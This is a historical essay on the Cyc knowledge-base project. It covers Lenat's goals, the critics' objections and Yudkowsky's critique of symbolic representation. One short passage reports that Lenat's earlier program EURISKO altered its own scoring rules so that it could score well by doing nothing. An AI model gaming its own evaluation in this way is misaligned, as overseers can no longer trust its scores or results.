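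Lenat wrote in 1995 that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had started Cyc knowing they had "little chance of success". The profile *Doug Lenat* opens with his remark that few people ever get a 2–10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works, and that anyone who does should take it.

Delay alone does little to refute a bet at such odds. Suppose the plan had a 10% chance of being sound, that a sound plan had an even chance of running as late as Cyc had by 2001, and that an unsound plan was certain to be that late. The delay then lowers the chance that the plan was sound from 10% to about 5%. Someone could accept that Cyc's record had not refuted Lenat and still think, as he had from the start, that the project would probably fail.

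### What would have counted against it

The third of the 1987 hypotheses, the empirical inquiry hypothesis, is that people understand intelligence so poorly that the best way to study it is to build programs and run them, provided the programs can surprise their makers and so prove them wrong. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that a program that cannot do this is, at worst, a "(self-) deceptive device masquerading as an experiment". They put one of Lenat's own early programs, PUP5, in this class because it could produce only the result he had built it to produce.

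EURISKO met the standard. In his 1997 essay on HAL, Lenat recalled often finding that the program had stopped during the night. Without anyone having planned it, the program had changed its own scoring rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries. It could then score well by doing nothing.

Typing assertions into Cyc could not produce surprises of this kind. The experiment was to see what happened as the number of assertions grew, so someone had to predict what should happen and when. Lenat sometimes made such predictions. He told WIRED in 1994 that if someone spoke of following a ball of yarn into a labyrinth, Cyc could not yet infer that the speaker felt like Theseus approaching the Minotaur, but that it would in 1997. This is an excellent test, provided that outsiders choose the allusions, because it has a date and an outcome anyone could recognise. By 1997, however,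 Cycorp was publishing little about how Cyc performed.

Lenat's reasoning also allowed for tests well below the threshold. He and Feigenbaum had arrived at their 20–50% figure by supposing that useful analogies are spread evenly over everything people know. A system with 30% of the concepts would then recognise about 30% of the analogies offered to it, and the number would grow gradually as concepts were added. A system with 15% would recognise half as many, and if it had to know both sides of an analogy to find one itself, it would find about a quarter as many. A Cyc at half its target should therefore have produced a modest but countable number of useful analogies. Counts from 1990, 1995 and 2000 would have tested the breadth hypothesis without Cyc having to reach the threshold. The 1995 article has no such count.

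Lenat and Feigenbaum had ranked their claims by the strength of the evidence. They considered the evidence "overwhelming" for the knowledge principle and strong for the breadth hypothesis. They saw a moderate basis for the three-stage programme, and only suggestive evidence that anyone could carry it out before 2000. Cyc's lateness refuted the claim about the date and weakened the case for the programme, but it hardly affected the knowledge principle, which expert systems had supported independently.

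The claim that a sufficiently large knowledge base will begin to learn by itself can't be tested unless it specifies a size. The versions that gave a number and a date could be tested, and those due by 2001 had failed. Lenat replaced them with larger numbers or later dates, and he could keep the general claim because he never said at what size he would give it up. His aims could also shift. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat described his goal as "mental amplification", or computers that help people think, and a Cyc that never learned to read could still have done some of that.

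Lenat held that hand-coding had to come first because neither reading nor learning could get far without it. This claim would be easier to refute than the rest of his case, though not with evidence from Cyc. A program that learned to handle language broadly, without anyone writing down common sense for it, would count heavily against the claim, but no such program existed around 2000.

### Lenat's last position

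By 2023, large language models, which learn statistically from enormous quantities of text, could converse about almost anything. Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of relying on neural networks alone, responded to them in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), a month before Lenat died. They listed sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, such as explaining its answers, revising its beliefs and reasoning about what others believe, and argued that language models struggled with most of them. Their examples were mistakes by chatbots of that year. One chatbot said that Romeo kills himself, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

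Lenat kept the core of his earlier view, that knowledge should be explicit, written in a logic about as expressive as English, with people checking each assertion. By then Cyc had tens of millions of hand-written assertions and had taken 2,000 person-years, ten times the 1987 estimate. That work let users inspect every step of an argument and see where each premise came from. He still described neural networks, including language models, as attempts at a free lunch.

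Lenat did change his position on how Cyc should reason. His team had assumed that Cyc would store its knowledge in a single form, and had failed to find one fast, general method of reasoning over it. They escaped what he and Marcus called a "trap" by storing the same knowledge in several forms and writing special-purpose reasoners, of which Cyc had 20 in 1989 and over 1,100 in 2023. The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until the team noticed that more than a million consecutive queries to it had timed out. They switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Lenat could argue, as he had in 1987, that each special method is itself a piece of knowledge. But people had to supply these methods too, often by asking human experts how they avoided Cyc's long chains of reasoning, so the hand-coding had spread from Cyc's knowledge to its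 reasoning methods.

Lenat and Marcus also conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not deep or broad enough, that its English was certainly worse than ChatGPT's, and that a trustworthy general AI would have to combine the two systems' approaches. They described work with the Cleveland Clinic as one model for this. Statistical analysis of patients' genomes found correlations between mutations and diseases, most of them spurious, and Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each correlation. A chain that ended in early osteoporosis, for example, might also predict slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the patients' records.

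Lenat and Marcus also wanted language models to help Cyc read. When Lenat's team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into CycL, the result looked nearly right at first glance, but it had the date touching the object. Lenat and Marcus thought such drafts might still be good enough for Cyc to repair. A language model could then translate its training text a few sentences at a time, and Cyc would correct each translation, compare it with what it already knew and store the result. This was learning by reading, the second stage of Lenat's original plan. In that plan, a million hand-written axioms were supposed to give Cyc the ability to read. Now that ability would come largely from a language model that had learned to read without them.

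## The skeptics' view that hand-coding would not scale

From the late 1980s, critics argued that a system like Cyc would never become generally intelligent, however many assertions people typed in. People usually shorten this to the claim that hand-coding "will not scale", which covers five objections: common sense contains too many facts, which affect one another; common sense is mostly skill; symbols get their meaning from use; people seldom reason by deduction; and competence has to come from acting in the world or from data. Hiring more people to type would help with the amount of knowledge, but not with the other problems.

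### Too many facts that affect one another

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since 1965, often pointed out how badly its founders had misjudged the size of common sense. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, recalled that Minsky had once hoped cataloguing ten million facts would be enough, but Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, put Minsky's early figure at only about 100,000. By 1982, Minsky was telling a reporter that AI was among the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Lenat's own estimate also rose. A project that can hire more people may be able to cope with a rising estimate, but the problem becomes serious if each new assertion also changes what the old ones imply.

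The 1998 lecture gives the example of a rule that, roughly, a child who already has one of something does not want another as a present. The rule is hard to file because it doesn't seem to be about birthday parties, household objects or gifts in particular. It is also false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have their own exceptions, such as a child with too many marbles, or a giant cookie, and the giant cookie stops being an exception if the recipient is a cookie monster. Whoever enters the rule has to find the assertions it conflicts with, and anyone adding something about marbles later has to find the rule.

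The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of assertions. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n assertions, so a million assertions make about 500 billion pairs. Most of these pairs consist of unrelated assertions, and nobody would check them all. Microtheories reduce the number further. If the million assertions are divided equally among a thousand microtheories, only about 500 million pairs fall within the same microtheory, a thousandth of the total. But this reduction depends on keeping the microtheories separate, and Lenat wanted common sense so that a program could carry knowledge from one subject to another.

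In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland found a case in which adding a true assertion would make Cyc's answers worse. He used a standard puzzle in which an assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots at Freda from point-blank range. The program's rules are that a shot in the head from a loaded gun is fatal, that loaded guns normally stay loaded until fired, and that living people normally stay alive. Anyone who hears the story concludes that Freda is dead. A program that just looks for the explanation with the fewest exceptions can't choose between that one and one in which the gun somehow became unloaded and Freda is alive, because each has one exception.

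Lenat's colleague Guha proposed to break the tie with knowledge about causes. Cyc would choose the version with the fewest changes that it could not explain. Its knowledge base contains the fact that shooting people kills them, so it can explain Freda's death. If the knowledge base contains nothing that unloads a gun, Cyc can't explain the unloading, and it picks the right version. Copeland pointed out that this works only as long as that knowledge is missing. Once someone enters the fact that taking out the bullets unloads a gun, Cyc can explain both changes and the tie returns. The story's silence about anyone taking out the bullets doesn't break the tie, because the story also doesn't say whether the gun was still loaded when it was fired, which is what the program is trying to work out. Guha might have found a better method, but with this one Cyc could have passed the test and then failed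 it as its knowledge base grew.

Contradictions spread in a similar way, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. If Rider is a statue, then "Rider is a statue or the moon is made of cheese" is true. If Rider is also not a statue, it follows that the moon is made of cheese. When Cyc found a contradiction, it went back to the premises and tried to reject one, using its staff's notes on which assertions were most likely to be false. If that failed, it compared the two lines of reasoning by criteria such as which had the stronger "causal flavour". Copeland considered such criteria weak, and causal flavour relies on the same treatment of causes that fails in the gun example.

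Dreyfus also thought that a system would have trouble finding the facts it needed as it grew. To understand a remark, it would have to classify the situation, search for all the facts that might be relevant, and then work out which of them were. Every new fact makes the search longer. But the more a person knows about a situation, the more easily other relevant things come to mind. Dreyfus concluded that people don't store and retrieve facts the way Lenat assumed.

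Lenat admitted that search slows as assertions accumulate, sometimes explosively. His remedy, in passages Dreyfus quoted, was "judicious adding of meta-knowledge", which is knowledge about what other knowledge to use. He planned to wait until Cyc was finding many remote analogies slowly, study what people know that lets them avoid such long searches, and enter that too. Dreyfus replied that this meta-knowledge would be "just more meaningless facts" and might make matters worse.

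This reply is too hasty, because adding information can make the rest faster to search, as a library's catalogue does. Lenat and Marcus's 2023 account partly supports both men. Cyc's general theorem prover had become useless, much as Dreyfus would have expected, but more than a thousand special-purpose reasoners kept the system working.

### Common sense as skill

Dreyfus's main objection would apply even to a computer that could search any number of facts instantly. He thought that most of common sense is know-how, an ability to deal with things and people, and that nobody had shown how to turn know-how into statements. His brother Stuart described how people acquire it. A beginner at chess follows rules about features that anyone can identify, such as material balance. A more experienced player notices features that depend on context, such as weakness on the king's side, and a competent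 one also sets goals. A master sees within seconds that White must attack on the king's side, and for a grandmaster the right move simply comes to mind.

Feigenbaum held that people who learned to tie their shoelaces by following a rule must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus compared this to claiming that, because we once needed training wheels to ride a bicycle, we must now be using invisible ones. He thought Lenat made the same mistake on a larger scale by assuming that everyday understanding consists of beliefs people hold without noticing.

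Dreyfus took an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu. In a society where exchanging gifts is important, a return gift must be different from the original and must come later, because giving an identical object back at once amounts to a refusal. Members of the society choose the gift and the delay by a sense of what is fitting, rather than working them out from a list of facts. Someone with a very good sense of this can even invent a new kind of gift or a new occasion for giving, and others will recognise afterwards that it was just right. Dreyfus argued that Cyc would have to understand stories about people who give gifts, including those who do something new, even if, as Lenat could say, it did not need to give any itself.

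Dreyfus used one of Lenat's own examples against him. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it," the word "it" means the dog. If the second sentence is "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it," the word means the window. Lenat used this to show how much a reader has to know. Dreyfus thought that readers imagine themselves in front of the window, which depends on having feelings and a body.

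Lenat answered in print that Cyc would describe perception, emotion and movement "down to some level of detail", enough to understand people who perceive, feel and move, or to reason simply about these things. A television programme that set Lenat against Dreyfus also used the case of Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but she acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus objected that Madeleine had feelings, a body that moved around in the world, and great skill at talking with people. Her case shows that common sense doesn't require sight or skilled hands, but leaves open whether a system with no body at all could acquire it.

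Dreyfus found the same difficulty in Lenat's account of analogy, on which the plan for discovery depended. Lenat advised that if two things have some unexplained similarities, a program should look for more. But everything resembles everything else in countless ways, so the program first needs a way to pick out the similarities that matter. Dreyfus cited the philosopher John Searle's example "Sally is a block of ice". Hardly anything that is literally true of blocks of ice is true of Sally. Both might be called unresponsive, but a bonfire is unresponsive in the same sense as ice. Lenat expected layers of metaphor to end in simple notions such as up, down, pain and cold, but Dreyfus remarked that creatures have these notions because of their bodies.

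Lenat's answer about the level of detail meets a weaker requirement than the one Dreyfus set. A few assertions about glass, noses and looking would be enough for Cyc to work out what "it" meant in that sentence, without having to press its own nose against a window. Other sentences will need other assertions. If the list never ends, the objection about skill becomes an objection about quantity again. But if a long, finite list would cover most of what people talk about, Dreyfus could be wrong about Cyc even if he was right about how people understand the world.

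Dreyfus accepted that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible. He also conceded his critics' point that describing how expertise feels does not reveal what produces it. He and his brother had first suggested that the brain might store holograms of past situations, which he later admitted was unconvincing. They found a better answer in neural networks, which could learn to respond to situations without anyone giving them rules.

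### Meaning and categories

In "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" (1991), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith responded to Lenat and Feigenbaum's three hypotheses. He argued that what a symbol means depends on how and in what situation a system uses it. An example from the AI researcher David Chapman, which Dreyfus quoted for a related purpose, illustrates this. The phrase "the cup I am drinking from" refers to different cups depending on who uses it and when, and it identifies each cup by what the user is doing with it. An assertion that a certain cup is on a certain table leaves out this connection to the user's activity.

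Microtheories partly answer the objection, since they let an assertion be true in one context and false in another. But people have to write down the contexts too. If a term's meaning depends on what its user is doing at that moment, the description of the context may leave that out, just as the assertion did.

Smith also thought Lenat was in too much of a hurry. Lenat's team proposed, in words that Copeland quoted, "to accomplish what others spend lives on" in a fairly short time. The team had spent most of its first five years on Cyc's ontology, and by 1990 Lenat thought only about a fifth of the remaining effort needed to go into such fundamentals. He regarded ontological engineering as empirical, experimental work, unlike the theorising that philosophers had done for millennia.

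Copeland criticized Cyc for treating a substance as the set of all its instances, so that gold was the set of all gold nuggets, rings, teeth and so on. Einsteinium came into existence in the twentieth century, but a set cannot come into existence. If there were one more gold ring, the set would be different, but gold would still be the same substance. And if all the gold in the universe disappeared except for a man's gold teeth, gold would, by Cyc's definition, be the same thing as those teeth. Copeland predicted that such mistakes would matter little while the knowledge base was relatively small but would disrupt Cyc as it grew.

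Lenat's experience led him to the opposite conclusion, that a poor choice of categories merely makes a knowledge base longer. In 2022 he recalled a Japanese dictionary project whose ontology divided everything into things with souls and things without. Large trees were in one group and small trees in the other, so its makers had to state twice that trees need water and sunlight, whereas Cyc's staff had to state it only once.

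Treating gold as a set is a more serious problem than dividing trees into two groups, which only requires some extra typing, because it allows a program to draw false conclusions. But those conclusions do harm only if somebody asks a question that depends on them, and a customer who wants to find errors in a payroll file never will. Copeland's prediction mattered most for the system Lenat eventually hoped to build, which would combine its knowledge in ways nobody had planned.

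### Reasoning that is not deduction

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, criticised a project similar to Cyc. In 1978 Patrick Hayes had called for an all-out effort to write common-sense knowledge in first-order logic, so that researchers could study it without also having to build programs. *A critique of pure reason* (McDermott, 1987) objected that this makes sense only if much of human reasoning is deduction or close to it, which McDermott denied. Axioms determine only what can be deduced from them, so if most thinking is not deduction, even a perfect set of axioms would leave most of it unaccounted for.

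If Cyc contains the rule that water in the fuel makes engines misfire, it can deduce a misfire from water in the fuel. A mechanic who hears a misfire has to reason from the effect to its cause. The mechanic may suspect water in the fuel but can't deduce it, because many other things could have caused the misfire. Good mechanics choose between the possible causes by what is common, what is easy to check and what they have seen recently.

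Copeland showed how easily logic can go wrong about causes. Cyc recorded a cause as an ordinary if-then statement with the label "causal". In standard logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its second half is true. Suppose Freddie has squashed a french fry with his fork. The statement "if Dan's foot comes down on the fry, the fry squashes" is then true because the fry did squash. A foot is also the kind of thing that can squash a fry, so nothing in Cyc's account of causes rules out labelling the statement "causal". A program that reasons back from the squashed fry may then conclude that Dan stepped on it.

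Other researchers took McDermott's argument seriously. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) largely agreed with McDermott's criticism of the view that most reasoning is deductive. A draft reply from John McCarthy's files, SAILDART's *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), called some of the difficulties real and others imaginary, and added some that McDermott had not mentioned. It still expressed optimism about logic, but allowed that the problems might take a long time to solve. Lenat defended Cyc in much the same way.

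Cyc still used frames when McDermott wrote, so he can't have been attacking its logic. The objection became more relevant when Lenat's team moved to CycL around 1990. Deniz Yuret applied it to Cyc in an unpublished paper, *The binding roots of symbolic AI* (1996). He thought the project had a respectable goal but an inadequate method, and he blamed three principles: that all knowledge must be explicit, that it must fit into one uniform framework, and that deduction must be the main way of reasoning.

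The complaint about deduction was partly unfair, because Cyc also weighed arguments for and against a conclusion. Cyc already had special-purpose reasoners, so the complaint about uniformity was partly out of date. Lenat never gave up the principle that knowledge should be explicit.

Vaughan Pratt reached a related conclusion after his short session with Cyc in 1994. He told Stanford Magazine that Cyc's premise was the problem, and that researchers should concentrate on making computers better at reasoning and manipulating facts. This contradicts Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that AI already had the reasoning methods it needed.

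### Competence from action or data

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) that a robot does better to use the world as its own model than to keep an internal description of it. His robots had layers of simple control circuits that linked sensors to motors, with no central store of facts. He thought perceiving and moving were the hard part of intelligence, because evolution took far longer to produce them than to add reasoning. He was criticizing symbolic AI in general, but Cyc was an extreme case because Lenat had deliberately left out perception.

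Chapman and Philip Agre, also at MIT, had a similar idea. They wrote two programs, Pengi and Sonja, that played computer games by responding directly to the situation, without a plan or a model of the game world. Dreyfus welcomed this work but objected that the programmers had decided beforehand which features of the game could be relevant, so the programs didn't have to discover them. People had still put in knowledge by hand, by selecting features instead of listing facts.

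Researchers who favoured learning offered another alternative. In a neural network, knowledge consists of the strengths of many connections between simple units, and training adjusts them until the network gives the right outputs. NETtalk, for example, learned to read English text aloud. Its makers gave it several pages of text and, for every string of seven characters, the correct pronunciation of the middle letter. It started with random connection strengths and produced noise, but after many hours of training, native speakers could easily understand it.

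Dreyfus found it most interesting that nobody could find a consistent set of rules or features inside NETtalk. When researchers retrained it from different starting connections, it learned the same task in a different way. This counts against the assumption that a system must contain a theory of a subject to be good at it. However, pronouncing words is very different from using common sense, and NETtalk did not understand the text it was reading.

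He also thought the problem of common sense would come back in these networks. A network has to treat new cases like old ones of the same type, and there are always several ways to define the type. If the network does something unexpected, it may have been using a different definition from its designer's. To generalise as people do, it would need a human sense of what is similar to what, and nobody knew how to give it one.

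In the 1990s, the arguments for robots and learning were a strong criticism of Cyc, but they were weak evidence that any other approach would produce common sense. Brooks's robots and the neural networks of the time did things that Cyc could not, but none of them could have explained why Wellington was sad when Napoleon died.

### Warnings before 1995 and verdicts after it

In 1993, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a set of reviews of Lenat and Guha's 1990 book, *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*. Elkan and Greiner (1993), in *Book Review*, discussed the main decisions behind Cyc's language and asked how anyone might validate claims about the system's performance. This worry was more practical than the five objections. Without an agreed test, neither Lenat nor his critics could show that they were right. Guha and Lenat replied in the same issue with "Re: CycLing Paper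 Reviews", which ran to 26 pages according to the bibliography dblp.

Lenat and Guha had been fairly candid about the risk. Copeland noted that their 1990 book gave Cyc a 50–60% chance of success at best, and Dreyfus heard Lenat give 60% on television. Lenat later remembered much lower odds, writing that he had started with little chance of success. He may have become more confident once the work was under way. But critics in the early 1990s were arguing against someone who thought he would probably succeed and in 1990 expected human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by the early years of the next century.

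All five objections were in print before 1995, which is roughly when the 1990 report predicted that Cyc would start learning by reading. The objections predict different kinds of trouble.

| Objection | Main critic and date | Trouble to expect as Cyc grows |
|---|---|---|
| Too many facts that affect one another | Dreyfus, 1992 | Slower answers, and new assertions that spoil old answers |
| Common sense is skill | Dreyfus, 1992 | Mistakes about everyday scenes, however many assertions people add |
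| Meaning depends on use | Smith, 1991 | Assertions that fail when Cyc applies them in a new situation |
| Little reasoning is deduction | McDermott, 1987 | The necessary facts are there, but Cyc can't draw the useful conclusion |
| Competence comes from action or data | Brooks, 1991 | Little progress until the system can perceive, act or learn |

The missed date is consistent with every objection in the table, so it supports the critics as a group without showing which of them was right. It is also consistent with a sound plan that needed more work. Choosing between the objections would require looking at the kinds of mistakes Cyc made.

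Dreyfus made the boldest forecast. He called Lenat's project "doomed" and thought it highly likely that the dream of building intelligence out of explicit representations would be over by the end of the century. He was right that Cyc would not reach its goal by then, but not everyone had given up on the dream. Cycorp was still in business in 2001, and Lenat expected rapid growth.

Some of the later critics had objections that did not depend on the delay. Copeland published his in 1997 but based them on what Lenat and Guha had written in 1990, so he would have had the same objections if Cyc had been on schedule. Pratt based his judgement on trying the system. He repeated it in 2002, when Cyc had about three times as many assertions as the version he had tried, because he thought the additional assertions did not address the problem.

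### From Cyc to every designed intelligence

Someone who accepts these criticisms can draw narrow or broad conclusions from them. The narrowest is that people cannot write down common sense by hand. A broader one is that no system built from facts and rules will be generally intelligent. The broadest is that nobody will ever design a general intelligence of any kind.

Dreyfus accepted the second of these and came closest to treating Cyc as decisive for it. He agreed with Lenat that the project was the last defence of the hope that symbols could produce broad, flexible intelligence, and he thought it faced all the old problems in their most daunting form. On that view, Cyc's failure would leave symbolic AI with very little. But he did not extend this conclusion to every system that people design. He went on to discuss programs that interact with their surroundings, neural networks, and reinforcement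 learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. He had separate reasons for doubting each of these.

Copeland, one of Cyc's harshest critics, was more cautious about what its failure would show. Guha and Lenat had written that if Cyc failed, this might show whether the symbolic approach was flawed, and how. Copeland replied that the project might collapse because the task was so difficult, leaving everyone "little the wiser" about its basic assumptions.

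In 2002 Stanford Magazine reported that skeptics had said from the start that Cyc wouldn't work, and that many still said so, in part because few of them had seen it in action. Pratt, the only skeptic the magazine named, proposed a different design and wanted researchers to build systems that reason better. Nilsson observed that most AI researchers accepted the problem of common sense and were trying to solve it part by part. Neither man treated Cyc as a reason to give up on designed intelligence.

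Cyc's main published critics therefore did not draw the broadest conclusion. They were a small group of academics with their own ideas about how AI should proceed, so they had little reason to condemn every design. People arguing casually about AI may have gone further. The published objections also do not apply equally to a seed AI that would gather its own knowledge. Its makers could avoid typing in millions of facts, but they would still have to answer McDermott's objection if their system reasoned mainly by deduction, and Brooks's if it had no contact with the world.

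Opinion of Cyc became harsher with time. In 1996 Yuret called the project both monumental and controversial. In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it a catastrophic failure. By then Cyc was thirty years old and learning from data had become the dominant approach in AI, so Domingos had a longer record to judge and a successful rival to compare it with. He condemned Cyc for its hand-coding but still expected researchers to succeed in designing a general learner, which he hoped would be a single algorithm able to derive all knowledge from data.

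## The AGI builders' view that the representation was wrong

Around 2000, a few people outside universities were planning to build a general AI. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the entrepreneurs Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss. Yudkowsky and Goertzel agreed with the skeptics that typing assertions into Cyc would not make it generally intelligent. But they put much of the blame on how Cyc represented knowledge, and thought a better design could still succeed.

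Yudkowsky made the most detailed case for this view. Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished web document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, on how to design a seed AI. One of its opening sections contrasted grounding with symbols. Yudkowsky (2000) announced a second version with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He reworked it in 2001 as *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) set out the theory behind his objections at length.

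Yudkowsky's most direct comment on Cyc came in July 2001, on the mailing list where Finney also wrote. Members were discussing Hiltzik's newspaper article, and one hoped that Cyc had solved how to get computers to understand words. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc didn't understand the sentences its staff typed in, because it didn't understand the words in them. He thought it was of little use for a program to work out that "the ball is red" applies the adjective "red" to the noun "ball" if the program had no visual cortex, no symbol for redness abstracted from experience and no prototype image of a ball.

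Yudkowsky allowed that Cyc might know which symbols tend to go together, and how some of them fit into a larger pattern such as a chain of causes. It might therefore understand "before", "after", "cause" or "supercategory", but not "ball" or "red".

### Renaming the symbols

The argument behind this view is older than Cyc. In 1976 Drew McDermott, who later criticised the use of logic in AI, published a satirical paper called "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". He complained about programmers who named a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and then assumed that it understood something. He suggested that they call it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anybody. He called such labels "wishful mnemonics". One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved little besides puzzles.

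McDermott meant this as a discipline to stop researchers from fooling themselves. Yudkowsky used it to make a stronger claim about semantic nets, which are networks of named concepts joined by named links. He wrote that if someone gave every symbol in such a network a random new name, such as G0025, nobody could work out whether G0025 had meant hamburger or chair.

A small example in CycL, again with simplified names, shows how the argument applies to Cyc:

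```
(isa Ball12 Ball)
(genls Ball Toy)
(colorOf Ball12 Red)
(implies (isa ?X Ball)
         (shapeOf ?X Round))
```

From these four assertions, the inference engine can derive that Ball12 is a toy and that it is round. An English reader will probably feel that Cyc knows a little about a ball. Now replace every name except the three that belong to CycL itself:

```
(isa G0012 G0025)
(genls G0025 G0031)
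(G0040 G0012 G0044)
(implies (isa ?X G0025)
         (G0051 ?X G0058))
```

The engine draws the same two conclusions in code, that G0012 is a G0031 and that G0012 has the relation G0051 to G0058. But the assertions could now just as well be about a dog. G0012 might be Rex, G0025 spaniels and G0031 dogs, and the other codes could express that Rex lives in Texas and that spaniels have long ears. The engine takes the same steps in both versions, so it can't have been using anything that the renaming removed, including the redness and roundness, which the reader had supplied.

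Adding more assertions of the same kind doesn't change this. If someone adds that balls roll, the engine gains another link between codes and can answer another question in code, but it still has nothing that connects G0025 to a ball.

The engine has special procedures for the names `isa`, `genls` and `implies`, but none for redness. When it meets `genls`, it moves from a kind to a more general kind. If someone renamed `genls` to G0003 in both the assertions and the engine's program, the engine would still make that move. So `genls` means "is a kind of" at least partly because of what the engine does with it. This would explain why Yudkowsky thought Cyc might understand "supercategory". He may have been too generous about "cause", since Copeland had shown in 1997 that a causal statement in Cyc differed little from an ordinary if-then statement.

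Lenat could hardly reject the test, because his team had used it against expert systems. He concluded that each term needed many more connections to other terms, but Yudkowsky concluded that such connections could not provide what was missing.

Stephen Reed, who worked at Cycorp, conceded part of this in May 2002 on another AI mailing list. He wrote that Yudkowsky had described the shortcomings of semantic nets well, and that Cyc had an average of ten assertions per term, which was "very far short" of what an AI needs to know about a concept. But Cycorp's researchers still believed that the knowledge base was the key. They thought the network had too few assertions and that adding more was a reasonable next step.

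### Whether a large network fixes its own meaning

The example about the ball also fits a spaniel because it contains so few assertions. A longer list would eventually rule the spaniel out, for instance by including enough about what balls are made of and what happens when somebody drops one. In a 2008 online debate about Cyc, a commenter compared this to codebreaking. A coded message of a few letters could mean almost anything, but a long enough one has only one sensible reading. For English text in a simple substitution cipher, where each letter stands for another, about thirty letters are usually enough. Similarly, a knowledge base with a million assertions might fit only the real world, in which case G0025 could only mean balls.

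The commenter added that finding this reading might take enormous computing power, and that a term would remain ambiguous if it appeared only a few times in the knowledge base. Cyc averaged ten assertions per term in 2002, so many of its terms might have been ambiguous for this reason.

If this is right, Yudkowsky's remark about hamburgers and chairs is too strong for a large network. Hamburgers are linked to cooking, eating and going bad, while chairs are linked to legs, rooms and sitting, and these patterns remain after the renaming. Yudkowsky accepted that a Martian could read a program full of facts about sums, without any hint of its purpose, and work out that it was about arithmetic. He denied that anyone could do the same with a semantic net, but he didn't say how many everyday facts would be too few for the Martian to work out what they were about.

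He had a better reply in a comparison by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who had likened a system of bare symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Harnad observed that codebreakers can sometimes decipher a lost language from texts alone because they already know another language and a good deal about the world. The commenter's argument therefore shows only that someone who already understood the world could find out what Cyc's symbols stood for, not that Cyc could.

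How much this matters depends on what Cyc is supposed to do. To answer a typed question, it only needs symbols with the right links to one another and to English words. Reed reported a lexicon of 10,000 English terms linked to Cyc's concepts, which connected Cyc to the outside world indirectly, through the people who typed the questions. Cyc would need more to recognise a ball in a photograph, or to learn something about balls that nobody had thought to enter.

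### Addition from a table

Yudkowsky also had an explanation of why common sense seemed to require an endless list of facts. He asked readers to imagine researchers who want a machine to add but do not know how addition works. They build an expert system and type in that two and two make four, that twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven, and so on. A 32-bit number can have about 4.3 billion values, so there are about 18 billion billion pairs to enter. At a million entries a day, this would take about 50 billion years.

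A computer's processor doesn't need such a table. It adds two binary digits and the carry from the previous column, which allows only eight possible cases, and repeats this for 32 columns. The researchers' mistake was to record the results of a process instead of building the process. Yudkowsky imagined them launching internet projects to collect the detailed knowledge they thought addition required, and discussing the "number grounding problem".

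On this account, many common-sense facts are like entries in the table. People don't need to store them, because they can imagine a situation and see what happens. This seems right for the melted statue, since anyone who can picture bronze melting can see that the shape disappears.

Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy was partly unfair, since it does not prove that AI researchers had made the same mistake. It is also unfair to Cyc, because CycL allows general rules. A few such rules would define addition for all whole numbers, so Cyc's staff would not have had to enter a table. The analogy works against Cyc only if people cannot write similar rules for the processes behind common sense, which is the point in dispute.

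In his main example of such a process, the reader closes their eyes and immediately pictures a triangular light bulb. Yudkowsky saw a pyramid with smooth edges. His mind had to take the shape from "triangle" rather than, say, the colour or the thickness of the lines. A triangle is flat and a bulb is solid, so he ended up with a pyramid. But a glass pyramid would have sharp edges that could cut someone, so his mind rounded them. All this took less than a second, and he was hardly aware of most of it.

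Someone could write `(shapeOf Bulb3 Triangular)` in CycL, but this would make none of those adjustments. Somebody would have to foresee each one and write a rule for it. Yudkowsky offered the exercise only as an illustration, because introspection is an unreliable way to find out how the mind works, but it gives a good idea of what he thought a named symbol lacked.

He did not think that attaching a camera to Cyc would fix this. In his view, most discussions of grounding went wrong by starting with symbols and then asking how to ground them. He wanted each concept to consist of patterns that could recognise examples in what the system perceived and also run in reverse to produce mental images. A symbol would name such a pattern. Cyc had started from the names, so its knowledge base would be of little use as the core of the system he had in mind.

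### Why Yudkowsky admired EURISKO

Yudkowsky thought much more highly of EURISKO than of Cyc. He granted that EURISKO's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, but still called them significant and unprecedented. He particularly liked that the program could take apart and modify its heuristics. He was surprised that other researchers had hardly reused this idea, and that even Cyc apparently had not. Self-improving heuristics might have been useful for tuning another program's settings, even if they had no place in its main design.

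He put this down to "physics envy", by which he meant the search for one simple principle that explains all of intelligence. Researchers who think this way treat each program as a test of a principle, and if the principle seems false, they throw away the whole program, including its useful parts. A more ordinary reason, he guessed, was that EURISKO's source code was not open and the program was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon.

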